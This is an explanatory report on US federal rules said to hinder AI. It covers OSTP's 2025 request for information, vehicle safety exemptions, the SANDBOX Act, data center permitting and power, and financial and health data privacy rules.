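# Federal rules that directly restrict AI, and the White House's 2025 request to name them

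## What OSTP asked, and what it counted as a direct hindrance

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). Congress and federal agencies wrote most of the rules that affect AI with other things in mind, such as cars, loans, medical records, power plants and government computers, often long before modern AI existed. A smaller group of rules targets AI itself. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, asked the public which of these rules unnecessarily hinder AI.

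America's AI Action Plan, a policy program that the White House issued on July 23, 2025, directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI innovation or adoption, and then to "work with relevant Federal agencies to take appropriate action." This was the plan's first recommendation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules* (2025). OSTP acted on it on September 26 with a request for information (RFI), a public call for comments that changes no rule by itself. OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the public until October 27 to reply. It covered statutes (laws that Congress passes), regulations (binding rules that agencies make under those laws) and guidance (an agency's statement of how it reads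 or applies the rules), along with forms and administrative processes.

### Six questions and five categories

OSTP argued that most federal rules assume human involvement: a person makes the decision and can explain it, supervises the process, and bears liability. Testing regimes also assume that a product stays the same after approval, which suits a pacemaker better than a diagnostic program that its maker keeps updating.

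OSTP therefore asked six questions. It asked which AI activities federal rules now inhibit or delay, and which specific rules do so, with legal citations. It asked which administrative tools agencies have but seldom use, such as waivers. A waiver is an agency's permission not to follow a stated rule, usually for a limited time and on conditions. OSTP also asked what changes would allow for AI where a legal regime cannot accommodate it at all, and what clarification would help where the law is vague. The last question was about barriers inside organizations. OSTP also sorted the barriers into five categories.

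| Category | What OSTP meant by it | Remedy OSTP suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | An older rule assumes a human operator and fits AI badly, though flexible application can often still serve its aim. | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programs, conditional approvals |
| Structural incompatibility | A legal framework has no room for an AI use, for instance because a statute requires a human decision-maker. | New legislation or a full revision of the regulation |
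| Lack of regulatory clarity | Existing law plausibly covers AI, but agencies have not explained how. | Guidance, interpretive rules, standards |
| Direct hindrance | A regulation directly targets AI and is a major hindrance to its development, deployment and adoption. | None |
| Organizational factors | Gaps in skills, capacity or awareness keep agencies from using the flexibility they already have. | None |

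Direct hindrance is the only category without a question of its own. OSTP mentioned only in its opening question that barriers may hinder AI "directly" or "indirectly." Its one example of a direct hindrance is guidance that keeps federal workers from using AI on their work computers "for reasonable use cases." The example is odd because it is guidance, and the category covers regulations. It also binds only the government's own staff, so it restricts a large customer for AI but doesn't restrict developers.

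To meet the definition, a rule must both target AI and be a major hindrance. Many rules meet only one of these requirements.

### The car without pedals

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) braking standard for light vehicles, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, requires a foot control for the brakes. The standard never mentions AI, but a manufacturer needs special permission to sell a car without a brake pedal, even if the car is designed for a computer to drive. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) classify this standard as a regulatory mismatch, alongside aviation rules that require a pilot to hold a medical certificate, which an autopilot cannot obtain. Their organization (ICLE) is a research group that favors waiting for evidence before regulating AI.

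They chose the right category under OSTP's definition. That does not make the standard any less of an obstacle. It ruled out a whole vehicle design, which is more than most guidance about AI has done. But it did not rule out automated driving, because the same software can drive an ordinary car that keeps its pedals and complies with the standard.

A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an exemption if its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. General Motors (GM) did so in January 2018 for a self-driving car derived from the Chevrolet Bolt. According to Fruits and colleagues, NHTSA reviewed the petition for 15 months before asking for public comment, and it still had not reached a decision when GM withdrew the petition in 2020. They do not say why GM withdrew it. The episode is good evidence that the process was slow, but weaker evidence that the standard alone blocked the car.

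The process has since led to an exemption for Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns. Zoox petitioned on August 22, 2025 to put up to 2,500 vehicles a year on the road that do not fully comply with eight standards, including No. 135, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes regulatory notices. NHTSA granted the petition on July 30, 2026, a little over eleven months later. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes this as the agency's first exemption of its kind for a passenger vehicle with no manual driving controls. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox had previously offered only free rides, in Las Vegas and San Francisco. It may now charge for them once state and local authorities agree, as Funk (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering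 wheels*.

NHTSA also wants to change the standard itself. It announced a rulemaking in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system will ever drive. Funk noted that the proposal, from June 2026, was still pending at the end of July. The agency plans similar updates to its standards on controls, lighting, mirrors and other equipment, and expects that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary.

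### How each kind of rule changes

How hard a rule is to remove depends on who made it and in what form. An agency can usually withdraw guidance quickly and on its own. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in his first week back in office. Within a month, the Department of Labor and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had taken AI-related guidance off their websites, according to *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026). The laws behind the guidance stayed in force, so an employer that screens applicants with AI still has to obey the Civil Rights Act, but with less official advice on how. OSTP's one example of a direct hindrance is similarly easy to remove, since the administration could do it without public comment or a vote in Congress.

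A regulation normally takes longer because the agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and give reasons for the final rule, which a court can then review. Repealing a regulation takes the same steps, which is why the pedal requirement stayed in force after NHTSA announced that it should go. An agency can sometimes move faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA used one in 2026 to open its exemption program to vehicles that a company had already built.

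Only Congress can change a statute. An agency can waive a rule only where a statute allows it, as the car safety law does for NHTSA. Many agencies have some waiver power, but the terms differ from law to law, and no single procedure lets an AI company ask all of these agencies for relief.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed such a procedure on September 10, 2025, about two weeks before the RFI came out. His *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would have OSTP run a "regulatory sandbox," in which companies try out products under relaxed rules while the government watches.

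A company would apply to OSTP, list each rule it wanted lifted, and describe the foreseeable risks and how it planned to reduce them. OSTP would have 14 days to pass the application to every agency responsible for those rules. Each agency would then have 90 days, with one possible extension of 30, to weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. If an agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume it had no objection. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the director of OSTP, whose decision would be final within the executive branch.

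A waiver would last two years, and the director could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director would have to renew it on request unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. In return, the company would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours and tell the public that it was operating under a waiver. Consumers would keep their existing right to sue for damages. The program would expire after 12 years.

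OSTP could also apply for waivers on its own initiative, and any company could then ask to use them. Kraus points out that if an agency refused, OSTP could appeal and rule on its own appeal. Every year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal permanently, and Congress could adopt it by simple majorities, with no filibuster in the Senate.

The bill would allow waivers of regulations and guidance, but not of statutes or state law. It could lift the foot-brake standard. It would do less for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which sought relief in its response to the RFI from the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes that requirement as well as a regulation, so it would still apply if the regulation were waived.

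Cruz's office presented the bill as a way to simplify regulation "while preserving accountability" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, supported sandboxes at a Senate hearing the day Cruz introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that he argued they would give innovators clarity and prevent "balkanized rulemaking."

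Opponents see the bill as much more than a testing program. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026 by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls it an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. The bill's definitions partly support that charge. An eligible product is one that "uses or contains, in whole or in part," an AI system, a category that will cover much of the economy as companies build AI into more of what they sell. "Risk of economic damage" means only tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, so a bad automated loan decision probably would not count.

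In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin also worries about favoritism, because a White House office would be exempting individual businesses with little oversight. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that an agency's silence would automatically lead to a waiver. That slightly overstates the problem, since OSTP "may proceed" after the deadline but need not, and no waiver takes effect until the company has a written agreement with both OSTP and the agency. Still, an understaffed agency could lose control of its own rules by missing the deadline.

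In June 2026, PolicySoup's tracker page *SANDBOX Act* listed the bill in Cruz's own committee with no recorded activity, and there is no sign of a committee vote since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The next Congress may be less receptive to it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) observes that incoming members want more regulation of AI, though any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who wants little regulation.

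The idea also appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill before the Senate in September 2026. Its section on "AI Innovation Labs" would let companies obtain exemptions from consumer protection laws for AI in financial services. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) argues against these exemptions.

### The answers

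The RFI drew far fewer comments than OSTP's earlier request for Action Plan ideas. The RFI's docket held 243 comments shortly before the deadline, and four days after the deadline Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) put the number at "hundreds." OSTP does not appear to have announced a final count. The earlier request drew more than 10,000 comments, which the White House (2025) published that April.

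Many trade associations responded, including TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose *Response to OSTP’s Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) praised the Action Plan. Much of what they wanted had little to do with federal rules on AI. Axios found that many industry groups and some think tanks asked the government to override state AI laws, which were outside the scope of the question, and to speed up permits for data centers and broadband. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, raised a plain case of unclear law. According to Kraus, it asked the Federal Reserve to confirm that 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models does not apply to generative AI.

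NetChoice, another technology trade group, came closer to OSTP's fourth category. It asked the administration to scrap the commitments that AI companies had made under President Biden, arguing that their terms were vague and that existing law already covered the subject. The commitments do target AI, but they were voluntary and many technology companies had signed them enthusiastically, so it is hard to call them a "major hindrance". The foot-brake standard, by contrast, stopped a product even though it never mentions AI.

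Other respondents asked for more rules. The American Council on Education wanted human oversight and strong privacy protection, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, proposed tiered, enforceable requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, feared that OSTP would treat civil rights law as a "regulatory mismatch," Axios reported, and called for mandatory independent audits of AI in areas such as housing, lending and employment.

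### The dispute over the question

Some critics thought OSTP should never have asked. The privacy group EPIC, in *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, called on OSTP to withdraw the "dangerous inquiry." EPIC complained that OSTP had asked only which laws hinder AI, and never which laws people need for protection from it. It also argued that lifting a law would be unfair to firms that had spent money complying with it when their rivals had not. Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025), of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, called the request "precisely the wrong question" in *OSTP’s Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*. They wanted OSTP to start again by gathering scientific evidence on the risks of AI, since Congress had set the office up to give impartial advice.

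Public Citizen (2025) reversed OSTP's premise, arguing that public distrust hinders AI and that safeguards are the remedy. It cited a Pew survey in which 62 percent of American adults lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and 59 percent doubted that industry would act responsibly. Khosla and colleagues add a Gallup poll in which 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed progress. These polls are good evidence of what people want from government, but they do not show that people would use AI more if the rules were stricter. Public Citizen also observed that American AI companies had reached record valuations under the existing rules. This suggests that neither those rules nor public distrust is crippling the industry.

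The evidence that regulation slows developers down is also thin. Kraus cites a 2025 survey in which 44 percent of small American companies developing AI said government regulation had delayed their products, compared with 59 percent in Europe. A trade association paid for the survey, and the companies reported the delays themselves. The figure covers regulation in general, so it doesn't identify which federal rule caused a delay.

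OSTP had already accepted much of the critics' principle in its notice. It wrote that realizing the benefits of AI "cannot be done through complete de-regulation" and depends on policy frameworks that protect the public interest. It also gave the critics' reason, that such frameworks build public trust and so lead to faster adoption. Two of its questions and categories also mentioned preserving a rule's objectives while changing its terms. But EPIC is right that OSTP did not ask in any of its six questions what protection is missing. Many respondents volunteered an answer, but OSTP had not promised to look for one.

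It is unknown what OSTP made of the answers. More than a year after the deadline, it does not appear to have published a report on them or a list of rules it considers unnecessary. Agencies have loosened some of the rules that respondents complained about, most clearly the pedal requirement, but crediting the RFI with that would be a mistake. NHTSA widened its exemption program in April 2025 and, as it announced, had used the program to let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles before OSTP issued the RFI. Zoox had also filed its petition for the commercial exemption a month before the RFI.

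## Permits and power for data centers

The environmental laws that trade associations blame for slow permits date largely from the 1970s and apply to a data center much as they apply to a factory. They don't target AI, so they aren't direct hindrances by OSTP's definition. How much they slow AI depends on where a company builds and where it gets its electricity.

Suppose a company wants to build a 300-megawatt data center on farmland it owns, part of which is wetland. It plans to run the site on its own gas turbines for a few years and then connect to the public grid.

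### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. Because NEPA binds agencies rather than companies, a private data center of any size comes under it only if an agency has to do something for it, such as lease it land, finance it or grant it a permit. The air permit does not count, because Congress exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA. NEPA applies here because the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has to decide whether the company may fill the wetland.

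The company supplies its plans and site data, and the agency chooses the level of study. A categorical exclusion covers kinds of action that normally have no significant effect. An environmental assessment is a shorter study for cases where it is unclear whether the effects would be significant. An environmental impact statement is a full study of effects and alternatives, with public comment on a draft. For large projects on a public federal dashboard, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* (2026) gives median times of about one month for an exclusion, 17 months for an assessment and 41 months for an impact statement. The center warns against applying these figures to NEPA reviews in general.

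INCOMPAS, a trade association for telecommunications and AI infrastructure companies, asked for one lead agency, one review that satisfies every agency, and synchronized deadlines. Pies and Abshire (2025), in *Comments of INCOMPAS*, describe a member's West Coast project that took over four years to start construction because of duplicative reviews under NEPA and state law. They do not say how much of the delay federal review caused.

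Congress had already granted much of this request in 2023. It amended NEPA to provide for a lead agency and, where practicable, a single document. It also set deadlines of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an environmental impact statement. Agencies often miss these deadlines. According to McKinsey's *Unlocking US federal permitting*, 61 percent of impact statements took more than two years just after the amendment, down from 71 percent before it.

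The Supreme Court has since narrowed NEPA review, holding in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review. The White House Council on Environmental Quality has also rescinded its government-wide NEPA rules, and each agency now writes its own, as the Compute Law Blog notes. That lets a willing agency move faster, but it also allows more of the variation between agencies that INCOMPAS members had already complained about.

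### Executive Order 14318

President Trump ordered faster permits two months before the RFI. His order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power lines, turbines and chip factories that serve them. He directed agencies to identify existing categorical exclusions that could help these projects and to work on new ones. He also directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its air, water and waste rules, and gave the Army 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide wetlands permit.

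The order also offers data centers federal loans, grants and land, which could subject a private project to a NEPA environmental review it would otherwise avoid. The order largely removes that risk for loans and grants by presuming that federal aid below 50 percent of a project's cost does not trigger a review. It contains no such presumption for federal land.

Finally, the order steers projects into FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015. Agencies agree on a public timetable for all of a project's federal permits, and opponents have two years to sue instead of six. The Permitting Council, the federal agency that runs the program, says it "does not change any statutory or regulatory requirement." To join, a project normally has to be subject to NEPA and cost more than $200 million.

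The first data center joined FAST-41 only in April 2026, according to the Permitting Council's *Press Releases*. The project is an expansion of a campus near Richmond, Virginia, by the developer QTS, and the Council lists the Army Corps as the lead agency. The Corps also leads the review of a campus planned by SB Energy, according to *PORTS Technology Campus Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage*. The late start may mean that few data centers have needed a major federal review, or that developers didn't think the program was worth joining.

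### The air permit

The turbines need an air permit under New Source Review, the part of the Clean Air Act that governs new sources of pollution. The requirements depend on how much the plant could emit in a year, which may be far more than it will actually emit. Where the air meets federal standards, a plant needs the most demanding permit if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, or 100 tons if it is in one of certain listed industries. Where the air fails the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or lower. These figures come from EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026).

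The company files an estimate of its emissions, a computer model of how they will spread, and an analysis of the available pollution controls. A state or local agency usually decides whether to grant the permit, under a program that EPA has approved, after hearing from the public. The process often takes a year or more, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026).

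INCOMPAS called EPA's approach "overly conservative" and asked for guidance on several points. Large fossil-fueled steam power plants are on the list of sources with a 100-ton threshold, but simple gas turbines are not, so INCOMPAS asked how EPA would treat a site that recovers waste heat without making steam. It also asked for clearer rules on when an agency must count separate pieces of equipment as one source.

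A company can avoid the major permit by accepting a legally enforceable emissions cap below the threshold, which makes its plant a "synthetic minor source," as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains. The company then usually needs only a simpler state permit. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes a Texas permit that caps the power developer VoltaGrid at 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the threshold of 50. The Environmental Integrity Project, the Sierra Club and Public Citizen have threatened to sue over this permit and another. Staying just under a threshold is legal if the cap is real. The groups' more serious allegation is that companies are splitting projects that should count as one.

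EPA has also proposed dropping the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for smaller sources. States could keep their own requirements, but a gas plant just under the threshold could be approved with no federal guarantee that its neighbors hear about it first.

In July 2026 EPA (2026) issued guidance that its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants, does not apply to plants with no connection to the public grid. INCOMPAS had asked for similar clarity about a different program, which covers pollution that crosses state lines. The exemption covers the turbines in this example at first, but the company may lose it when it connects to the grid.

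Harder reports that EPA is also considering whether to treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment, which could make them easier to permit. Elon Musk's AI company xAI is in court over turbines near the Tennessee-Mississippi border, partly over this question. EPA laid the groundwork in a January 2026 rule, where it also acknowledged concerns about air quality when many temporary turbines run in one place.

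### What a company may build first

EPA's current rules forbid companies from laying foundations or underground pipes for polluting equipment before they have an air permit. In September 2025, about two weeks before the RFI, EPA issued guidance that could allow some of this work, including work on concrete pads and utility trenches, to start earlier, according to Power Magazine's *EPA Streamlines Preconstruction Permitting to Accelerate Power Plants*. INCOMPAS still asked for clearer rules on this in October.

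In May 2026, EPA proposed writing the change into its regulations. Under the proposal, a company could build offices, many walls and roofs, and utility connections before it had a permit, as long as it had not designed them specifically for equipment that pollutes. Since computers emit nothing on site, the company could probably build much of the data center while waiting for permission to install the turbines. The rule was still a proposal in September 2026, and EPA does not appear to have finalized it since.

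EPA argues that concrete does not pollute and that the permit would protect public health as well as before. A coalition of environmental groups disagrees in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026), arguing that the Clean Air Act's ban on building a "major emitting facility" without a permit covers the whole plant. In areas with poor air, the agency also has to compare alternative sites and sizes before issuing a permit, and find that the benefits significantly outweigh the environmental and social costs.

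The coalition's case is strongest on this last point. An agency can hardly weigh alternative sites fairly once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one. EPA's argument is stronger in areas with clean air, where the statute has no such balancing test, though even there the public may propose alternatives at a hearing. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so EPA would have to persuade judges that its reading is the best one. A developer that built early would risk a court rejecting that reading.

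### The wetland

Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit to put fill in protected waters, including many wetlands. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court limited the wetlands covered to those with a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water. If the company's wetland has no such connection, the company needs no federal permit to fill it, and NEPA may not apply either.

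Otherwise, the company applies to the Army Corps with its design, the area it wants to fill and its plans to make up for the damage. The Corps must identify the least environmentally damaging practicable alternative, so it often cannot finish its review until the company has settled its layout. The GW Regulatory Studies Center puts the median review time at 10.4 months, although it was nearly 28 months for projects that FAST-41 formally covers.

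A nationwide permit is much faster than an individual one. It approves a whole category of small fills in advance, and the Corps does the NEPA review when it issues the permit, so each project doesn't need its own. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a nationwide permit for data centers, as the Action Plan had recommended. The Corps has since partly met that request. According to the Compute Law Blog, a nationwide permit that took effect in 2026 explicitly covers AI data centers. But this is the existing permit for commercial development, which limits each project to half an acre of fill. It will help companies that can redesign their sites around the wetland, but a project that has to fill several acres still needs an individual permit.

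### Connecting to the grid

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, told OSTP that long waits to connect to the grid were holding up AI. Sill, Scribner and Rosenbaum (2025), in *Comments of Reason Foundation*, blame the waits on the rules of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity. They also blame NEPA for slow nuclear licensing. They mainly asked for a general audit of rules that conflict with innovation.

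They are partly right about FERC. Its long queues for connecting power plants to the grid limit the supply of electricity for everyone, including data centers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical plant completed in 2023 had first asked to connect almost five years earlier. But a data center is a customer, and customers have traditionally applied to their local utility on terms that states oversee. The utility studies each request and decides what new lines and substations are needed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC in October 2025 to take charge of connecting very large customers, which he would not have needed to do if federal rules already governed those connections. That December, FERC also ordered PJM, which runs the largest U.S. grid, to write clearer rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant.

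INCOMPAS wanted FERC to lead the permitting of interstate power lines. It also asked the administration to explore using federal authority to take private land for the lines where states or local opponents cause unreasonable delays. This would speed up some lines by overriding the objections of people who live along them.

Data centers may raise household electricity bills, which is a further reason for caution. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a data center may spread part of the cost over its other customers. The administration responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, whose signatories promise to supply or buy all the power they need and pay its full cost. The pledge is sensible, but state regulators still decide how most utilities divide their costs, and the environmental permits do not determine who pays.

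### The trillion-dollar figure

Pies and Abshire, citing McKinsey, write that $240 billion to $280 billion of infrastructure investment enters federal permitting each year and that the process takes four to five years on average, which is "stalling" $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

The last number is roughly the first multiplied by the second, so it adds no evidence of its own. Four years at $240 billion is $960 billion, and five years at $280 billion is $1.4 trillion. The total also includes all money under review as stalled, even for projects that have just applied. If every permit took exactly one year, $240 billion to $280 billion would still count as stalled at any time.

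McKinsey weighted its average by project cost, so a few huge projects count for far more than many small ones. The averages also vary by sector, from two or three years in manufacturing to eight or nine in mining. The total covers eight sectors and is not an estimate of delayed AI projects. McKinsey's more useful finding is that cutting a year from federal permitting would unlock at least $22 billion in returns on investment.

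INCOMPAS also cites the Permitting Council's claim that FAST-41 projects got a decision nearly 18 months sooner. The council's *FAST-41 Fact Sheet* compares projects that chose to join with projects that did not. Companies that join may have better-prepared applications or more money, which would make the program look more effective than it is, or they may have harder projects, which would make it look less effective.

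The estimated time savings from FAST-41 depend heavily on which projects are used for comparison. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's data, the median impact statement took 30 months for projects covered by FAST-41, 53 months for transportation projects, and 32 months for the remaining projects outside the program. Covered projects were therefore almost two years faster than transportation projects but only two months faster than the others. According to slides by Patel (2025), covered projects finish 25 percent faster. If that figure and the claimed 18-month saving used the same baseline, ordinary reviews would have to take six years. FAST-41 may well help, but these figures can't show that it would save a data center 18 months.

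### Where the time goes

The sources here don't separate data center delays caused by federal permits from other delays. A major air permit often takes a year or more, while buyers of large gas turbines have recently had to wait several years for delivery. If a company orders its turbines and applies for the permit at the same time, the permit may add no delay. Small temporary turbines arrive much sooner, so the permit is more likely to delay projects that use them. This may be why the legal fights are about temporary turbines and emissions caps just below the threshold for a major permit.

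Local opposition can stop a project. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of U.S. projects that faced delays or cancellation amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. That opposition has probably grown since. In a Gallup poll that Harder cites, about 70 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area, most often citing environmental and resource concerns. PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark on data center plans* (2026) describes a backlash that changed the midterm elections.

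Federal reform cannot remove that obstacle and could make it worse. A permit hearing lets neighbors question a plant's pollution before construction starts. If they lose that chance, they can still turn to zoning boards, state legislatures and the courts. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Harder that faster construction and strong environmental safeguards "are not mutually exclusive." That is plausible for reforms that address duplicate paperwork and missed deadlines, but less plausible for a rule that lets a company build before the hearing.

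Developers may want predictable approvals more than fast ones. In a survey of renewable energy developers, 72 percent wanted more predictable outcomes from federal approvals and only 12 percent wanted shorter timelines, according to PV Tech's *Federal permitting delays in the US could drive cost of renewable energy*. Data center developers may have different priorities, but they need the same new power plants.

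Only Congress can make many of these changes last. In *Ready. Set. Let's Build*, Business Roundtable supports a bipartisan permitting bill, the American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026. The administration's efforts to block wind projects stalled permitting talks in Congress for more than two months before they resumed, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*.

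## Limits on data, and security approval for government systems

An AI company with a finished data center still needs data it can lawfully use, and if it wants federal customers, it needs the government's approval to handle their data. The main rules on both apply equally to ordinary software, so they aren't direct hindrances either. Some of them slow AI, but in several cases the relief that respondents asked for already exists.

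### Bank customers' data

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 restricts how financial institutions share customers' nonpublic personal information, such as account balances and card purchases. Before a bank gives this information to an outside company, it normally has to tell customers and let them opt out. The opt-out rule covers disclosure, so it does not stop a bank from training a model on its own computers.

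The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told OSTP that these limits hinder AI training, particularly when sending data to a cloud provider counts as "sharing" and triggers the opt-out. Suppose a bank uploads customer records to rented cloud servers to train a model that spots fraudulent card payments. The upload may well be a disclosure to an outside company, but the U.S. Code's *Obligations with respect to disclosures of personal information* gives customers no right to opt out when that company is performing a service for the bank. The bank only has to disclose the arrangement and require the provider by contract to keep the data confidential.

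The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act to most lenders through Regulation P. The CFPB's *Exception to opt out requirements for service providers and joint marketing* also requires the contract to bar the provider from using the data for anything else. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a parallel exception for the firms it regulates, in the eCFR's *Exception to opt out requirements for service providers and joint marketing*.

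The bank in this example can disclose data even more easily because it is fighting fraud. The CFPB's *Other exceptions to notice and opt out requirements* allows a bank to disclose data to prevent "actual or potential fraud" without offering an opt-out or meeting the service-provider conditions. The Chamber asked for explicit exceptions for fraud prevention and security, but the statute has always included both.

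The Chamber also wanted clearer rules on anonymized data. Regulation P already excludes "blind data" without identifiers such as names and account numbers, according to the eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (2011). The Chamber has a better case here, because removing names may not make spending records anonymous. A 2015 study of 1.1 million people's card records by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of them. Guidance on how hard it must be to re-identify someone would help both banks and their customers.

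The Act matters more when the cloud provider wants to use the bank's records to improve a model it sells to others. Under the CFPB's *Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information*, a company that receives data under the fraud exception may use it only for that purpose, so training a general product on it would be hard to justify. The bank could still share records for training if it let customers opt out and excluded those who did. Without the limit on reuse, customers would lose their say in whether an outside company builds products from their spending records.

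The Chamber's remaining complaint is that lawyers take a long time to confirm that an exception applies. That is plausible, though the Chamber gave no figures. Regulators could probably fix the delay, without harming customers, by stating that training on a rented cloud falls under the existing exceptions.

Congress is considering a stricter law. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced *H.R. 8398* (2026), the GUARD Financial Data Act, in April 2026. According to the House Financial Services Committee's *Section-by-Section* (2026), banks could collect and disclose only the data reasonably necessary for each purpose. They would need a customer's consent to collect sensitive data, such as precise location, or to disclose it to outside companies. They would also have to describe their use of AI in their privacy notices. The bill keeps exceptions for service providers and fraud prevention,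 so the bank in the example could still train its model.

In return, the bill would override state privacy laws for banks. *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, says the industry has wanted this for years. *GLBA Modernization Legislation* (2026), from the law firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, predicts that banks would have to define and document their purposes for using data. A bank that collected records to run accounts might then have to separately justify sending them out to train a model. The bill was still before Congress in August 2026 and faces the same January deadline as the SANDBOX Act.

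### Patients' records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. Under its privacy rule, a hospital that wants to train a model on patient records has several routes:

- **Permitted purposes.** The hospital may use records without asking patients for treatment, payment and "health care operations," which include improving its own care. A hospital could train a model to warn its nurses of sepsis this way.
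- **Consent.** Patients may sign an authorization that describes the use. If the work is research, a review board can waive this requirement when the risk to privacy is minimal and the research would be impracticable without the waiver.
- **De-identification.** The hospital may remove 18 kinds of identifiers, or have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA then no longer applies to the data.

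A hospital can also share partly de-identified records for research, public health and operations. It removes names and other direct identifiers but keeps details such as dates, and the recipient signs an agreement not to identify anyone.

HIPAA therefore blocks vendors fairly firmly from taking identifiable records to build a commercial product without authorization or a waiver. It also slows other work. Doctors' notes are hard to de-identify because a name or a telling detail can appear anywhere in the text. Removing the 18 identifiers also removes exact dates, which a model may need to learn how an illness progresses, so a developer may have to pay for an expert instead.

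Dates are removed because ordinary facts can identify people when combined. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were enough to identify 87 percent of Americans. A later estimate was 63 percent.

The Chamber asked the government to modernize HIPAA so that companies could use more data for AI training, but it did not name a provision to change. The organizations that hold the records were less eager to loosen the rule. The American Hospital Association, in *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025), calls HIPAA "more than sufficient to protect patient privacy." It mainly objects to state laws that add to HIPAA, and wants Congress to override them. The Federation of American Hospitals (2025), which represents for-profit hospitals, would also keep HIPAA as the framework and de-identify data where possible, though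 it warns against "excessive restrictions on AI training data." The American Medical Informatics Association supports AI for clinical paperwork and wants to preserve strong privacy protections.

Some respondents wanted stronger protections than HIPAA provides. The Health IT End-Users Alliance (2025), a coalition of hospitals, doctors and other users of medical software, asked for a ban on secondary uses of data without consent and on practices that could let someone re-identify patients. A strict ban on secondary uses could also block the use of de-identified data, which many developers rely on. The alliance and the American Hospital Association both want AI companies that hold health data outside HIPAA to meet the same standards as hospitals.

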